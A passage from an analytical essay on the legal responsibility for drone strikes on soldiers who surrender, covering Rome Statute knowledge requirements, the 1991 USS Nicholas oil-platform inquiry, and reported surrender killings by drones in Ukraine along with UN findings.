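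The choice of weapon matters most in the 7-second version. A pilot steering an FPV drone all the way could have received the picture, reacted and sent his command by about 8.6 seconds. He could have turned the drone away until about a second before impact, so he would have spared the soldier with 0.4 seconds to spare before that cutoff. This doesn't make the choice of the loitering munition unlawful. But if an FPV crew was ready and the commander had been broadcasting surrender appeals to that treeline, he should have to explain why he didn't use the FPV drone.

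### When the killing is a war crime

The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Its Article 8(2)(b)(vi) makes it a war crime, in a war between states, to kill or wound a combatant who has surrendered after laying down his arms or losing all means of defence. A separate provision covers civil wars.

A prosecutor has to prove that the accused killed or wounded someone, that the victim was *hors de combat*, and that the accused knew the facts that put him in that position. Proving the surrender may be fairly easy if there is video. Case Matrix Network, an online guide to proving international crimes, lists the usual evidence, such as a soldier laying down his arms and raising his hands, or a ship's crew taking to the lifeboats.

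Proving awareness is much harder. Article 30 of the Rome Statute defines knowledge of a circumstance as awareness that it exists. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I also protects a person whom the attacker *should* have recognised as surrendering, but the Statute has no such wording for this crime. An operator who carelessly misses a surrender can therefore put his state in breach of Article 41 without committing a war crime.

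Late and unseen surrenders seldom lead to criminal liability. When the operator committed the munition, the soldier was carrying a rifle and was a lawful target. If the soldier raised his hands at 7 seconds, the operator learned of it too late to change the outcome. If the soldier raised them at 3 seconds while the operator was looking elsewhere, the operator never learned of it.

Even an operator who saw the surrender in time may have an arguable defence if the munition was flying itself, because after the surrender he only failed to send a wave-off. The Rome Statute has no general provision on crimes committed by omission, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the killing was a single act that continued until impact. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords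 upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and then knowingly left it alone. That reasoning fits the loitering munition well, though the decision doesn't bind the ICC.

An operator might also say that he saw the soldier's hands but suspected a trick. If he honestly thought the soldier was reaching for a grenade, he was mistaken about the facts, which could be a defence. If he recognised the gesture but let the munition hit because other soldiers had faked surrender, he knew the facts and took the risk that this surrender was genuine.

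A mistake about the law is generally no defence. The Apache crew in Iraq knew that the two men wanted to surrender, because they had reported it to their headquarters. The lawyer's advice that nobody can surrender to an aircraft didn't change what they knew. Neither Iraq nor the United States had joined the ICC, so the case is only an illustration.

Commanders may not always be able to protect their operators by keeping them from seeing a surrender, for instance by having them switch the video off after the commit. After the Second World War, a British military court tried Helmuth von Ruchteschell, who had commanded a German raider, for his attacks on merchant ships. According to Case Matrix Network, the court's legal adviser told its members that they could convict him even if the raider never received a surrender signal, as long as he had "deliberately or recklessly" made it impossible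 for the ship to send one. The Rome Statute defines knowledge more narrowly, and recklessness alone would probably not meet that definition today. But an order not to watch is still strong evidence that somebody expected surrenders and didn't want to know about them.

### Responsibility short of a war crime

**Command responsibility.** Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his control if he knew or should have known of them and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than the one applied to the operator, but the commander is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime. An operator who never saw the surrender has committed none, so Article 28 doesn't make a commander liable for leaving nobody to watch for a surrender. The article matters more when an operator knowingly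 kills someone who has surrendered and his commander has tolerated earlier cases or suppresses the report afterwards.

A commander who declares that no quarter will be given commits a separate war crime, and a prosecutor doesn't have to connect the declaration to a particular death. So a reviewer should ask what the unit had been told about prisoners as well as what happened in the ten seconds of the dive.

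An army can discipline soldiers for carelessness that a war crimes court can't punish, but only if they broke a rule. If standing orders require the operator to watch until impact and he left to smoke a cigarette, the case is simple. If there is no such order, the army will struggle to punish him and needs to issue one.

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation. This responsibility does not require proof of what the operator knew or intended. If a reasonable operator would have recognised the surrender in time, the state has breached Article 41, even if no individual deserves punishment. The dead man's family would rarely have the video needed to show the breach.

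The answers to the five questions also show what to fix. If another crew saw the surrender, the radio plan failed. If everyone was watching and the hands were too small to see, the unit needs a better camera or a later abort point. In the 7-second version nobody deserves blame, but a commander who sees several such deaths in a month should change the weapon or the dive angle. Reviewers should also examine successful wave-offs, because these show how much time operators need, and operators will talk about them more freely than about a death.

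### The oil platforms, 1991

The best-documented official inquiry into an attack on people who may have been surrendering predates modern drones. On the night of 18 January 1991, early in the Gulf War, American forces operating from the frigate USS *Nicholas* raided nine oil platforms off Kuwait, where Iraqi troops had reportedly been firing at allied aircraft. The Americans killed five Iraqis, wounded three and took 23 prisoners.

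Six to eight hours earlier, helicopter crews had reported two Iraqis on separate platforms, each waving a light piece of cloth. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Copters Told to Fire on Iraqis Who Appeared to Surrender* (1991), a Navy board found that the frigate's captain, Commander Dennis Morral, considered the reports contradictory and concluded there was no "general surrender". He told subordinates not to pass the reports to higher command. Passing them on might have delayed the raid.

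The five questions are easy to answer here. The apparent surrender was visible hours before the helicopters opened fire, and Morral knew of it. The last chance to abort was the order to fire. Nobody kept watching, because Morral thought more flights would warn the Iraqis, who the Americans believed were finding targets for anti-ship missiles. He didn't call off the attack. The choice of weapon hardly matters, since helicopter crews can hold their fire.

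So this surrender, if it was one, came before approval, but it is harder to tell whether it was one. In *The Obligation to Accept Surrender*, Robertson (1993) asks what an officer owes an enemy whose signs of surrender are ambiguous or mixed. Buchan describes the study as an examination of whether the men on the platforms had effectively surrendered. The evidence is mixed. Only one of the 23 prisoners mentioned trying to surrender, and Kuwaiti naval personnel had warned Morral that Iraqis on oil rigs had used offers of surrender as a ruse during the Iran–Iraq War.

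The board concluded that Morral had shown "extremely poor judgment" but had not broken the rules of engagement or the laws of war. It recommended a nonpunitive letter of caution, which would not go in his personnel file, and let him keep his Silver Star. Several military lawyers and officers privately suggested that he should have lost the medal.

The board's finding about the withheld reports was well founded. Fear of alerting the Iraqis was a reason not to send more flights, but it didn't justify keeping the sightings from his superiors. The board's legal conclusion is more doubtful, at least as the newspaper reported it. A surrender doesn't have to be general, so two men can surrender while the rest of a garrison fights on. Nobody may then target those two, although, as Buchan notes, an attack on the others may lawfully harm them incidentally. It is unclear whether either of the two was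 among the dead.

An anonymous letter, which officials believed a sailor on the *Nicholas* had written, prompted the investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Probes Report Iraqis Were Shot While Giving Up*. The letter alleged that the Iraqis had raised white flags as the helicopters and speedboats bore down on them, which would be closer to a surrender between approval and impact than the earlier sightings were. The newspaper's later account of the findings covers only those sightings.

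In the same war, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to a drone after a first strike. Jasutis and colleagues recount that an unarmed American Pioneer was checking the damage from naval gunfire when several soldiers signalled to it during a low pass. Ground troops later landed and captured them.

### Surrenders to drones in Ukraine

Some surrenders in Ukraine are arranged in advance. Under the "I Want to Live" project, as Jasutis and colleagues describe it, a Russian soldier contacts a hotline and receives coordinates. He waits there for a drone and raises his hands when he sees it. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, then leads him slowly to Ukrainian troops. If he loses sight of the drone, he waits for another. By January 2023, the project had reported more than 4,000 requests to surrender, though not every request necessarily led to a surrender. No strike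 should be under way against a soldier surrendering this way if the project has told every unit that might attack him.

Other surrenders are improvised. Censor.NET's undated report *Russian soldier took off his body armour, raised his hands* describes a man who bows repeatedly to a Ukrainian drone and strips off his armour to show that he won't fight. The operator spares him and leads him to border guards, who take him prisoner. The footage shows that an operator can recognise a surrender through a drone's camera and act on it. It doesn't show whether anyone had approved a strike on him before he surrendered.

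Several recent reports describe Russian drones attacking Russian soldiers who were surrendering. In October 2026, Ukraine's 42nd Mechanized Brigade published video of a soldier who came out of a bunker after Ukrainian pilots had destroyed it. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Rusové zaútočili na vlastního vojáka. Chtěl se vzdát*, he had his hands up and was waving a white cloth, and Ukrainian operators wanted to guide him to safety when a Russian FPV drone wounded him. UA.NEWS's *Soldiers from the 42nd Mechanized Brigade evacuated a wounded invader* reports that Ukrainian soldiers then evacuated him with a ground robot. Aktuálně.cz adds that nobody had independently confirmed the circumstances of the attack.

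| Case, as one side reported it | When the surrender came | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier at the destroyed bunker, October 2026 | After a first Ukrainian strike | Russian drone wounded him |
| Two men in a drainage pipe, Kharkiv region | After first Ukrainian strikes | Russian drones killed both |
| Two men running to Ukraine's 24th Brigade | Apparently before approval of the Russian strike | Russian drone killed one; the other reached Ukrainian lines |
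| Soldier on the Orikhiv front, October 2025 | Apparently before approval of the Russian strike | Russian drone killed him |
| Ukrainian soldier near Kupiansk | Apparently before approval of the Ukrainian strike | Ukrainian drone killed him |

Both Ukrainian and Russian drones threatened the men in the pipe, and each side's actions need a separate timeline. For the Ukrainian crews, the surrender came after a first strike, so any approval for another had lapsed. For the Russian crews, it apparently came before approval, since by the Ukrainian account Russian drones spotted the men only after they had left the pipe and were following a Ukrainian drone's directions. If the Russian operators understood what they were seeing, they knew the men had surrendered, which attackers usually don't know when a surrender comes late. But a man walking towards Ukrainian lines beside a Ukrainian drone might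 look like a Ukrainian, so only the operators' orders or radio traffic could rule out a mistake.

It is also unclear whether the ICC's crime covers an army that kills its own soldiers as they surrender. The older Hague Regulations forbid killing "an enemy" who has surrendered, and the rules on surrender exist mainly to restrain the other side. The Rome Statute refers to "a combatant", so it could be read as also protecting a soldier from his own army.

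Even the facts of these cases are uncertain. Censor.NET's *Occupiers surrendered to soldiers of 3rd Brigade but were eliminated by drones* reports that the men in the pipe signaled their surrender after Ukrainian drones dropped "supplies", so in that version they were accepting help. The Ukrainian outlet Glavnoe describes the drops with a word that in this war usually means munitions, so in its version they were surrendering under attack.

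Censor.NET's *Russians used drone to eliminate their accomplice, who was going to surrender* is the source for the two running men. It calls them "invaders" and gives no times. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone kills own soldier attempting to surrender to Ukraine* (2025) relies on Ukraine's Southern Defence Forces for the Orikhiv case, and on a Ukrainian defence site for the claim that such killings are not isolated. The Kupiansk case comes from Life.ru, a pro-Kremlin outlet, which claims that a Ukrainian drone killed the Ukrainian after Russian drones had been escorting him for about 25 minutes. If such escorts take roughly that long, a man who surrenders to a drone can remain exposed for far longer than the half-minute or so that a drone-fired missile takes to arrive.

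Brigades on each side have a motive to publish videos of enemy soldiers whom they saved or whose own commanders killed them, but not of a man who raised his hands a second before their drone hit him. Failed surrenders that nobody saw leave no video. The published cases therefore can't show how often operators break off a strike.

### What the UN has verified

The UN human rights office, OHCHR, applies stricter checks. Its *Report on the Human Rights Situation in Ukraine* for September to November 2024 covers four drone killings of soldiers who appeared to be *hors de combat*, three Russian and one Ukrainian. OHCHR worked out where each video was filmed and commissioned an analysis to estimate when. In one video, an FPV drone hits a badly wounded Russian lying on the ground with no weapon in his hands. In another, a drone drops an explosive on a Ukrainian who is already wounded and burning.

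All four men were already incapacitated by their wounds when the drone that killed them attacked, and OHCHR doesn't describe any of them as surrendering. These cases are therefore closer to a second strike on a casualty than to a surrender between a strike's approval and the weapon's impact. The report also quotes a Russian prisoner whose commanders had told him not to take Ukrainians prisoner, because it was "logistically cumbersome". Drone operators could easily reason the same way, since they can't take anyone prisoner themselves.

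Most of the killings of surrendered soldiers that the UN has documented did not involve a drone strike. In early 2025, the UN monitoring mission reported 79 executions of Ukrainian prisoners in 24 incidents since the end of August 2024. *‘Alarming rise’ in Russian executions of Ukrainian prisoners* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that Russian troops shot many of them on the spot after they surrendered or while holding them. By 2026, OHCHR had verified that Russian forces had executed 129 Ukrainian prisoners and others *hors de combat* since February 2022. The executive summary of OHCHR's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation*, which covers December 2025 to May 2026, reports further executions but no drone killings of people who were surrendering.

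That silence is weak evidence that such killings are rare. OHCHR includes a finding when an ordinarily prudent observer would have reasonable grounds to believe it (*Situation of human rights in Ukraine*, 2026). This standard is lower than a criminal court's, but the evidence on drone strikes at the front often fails to meet it. Russia refuses OHCHR access to the territory it occupies, and the attacker usually holds the only complete recording.

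OHCHR's geolocation can establish where a man died and its timing analysis roughly when, but the answers to the five questions can depend on differences of seconds. An outsider would need the times of the approval, the first sign of surrender, the last point at which the strike could be aborted, and the impact. None of the published accounts of drones and surrender in Ukraine described here gives all four, so no one can say with confidence from these accounts that any of the surrenders came between approval and impact. An army could release those times without showing the video or revealing where its operators were.
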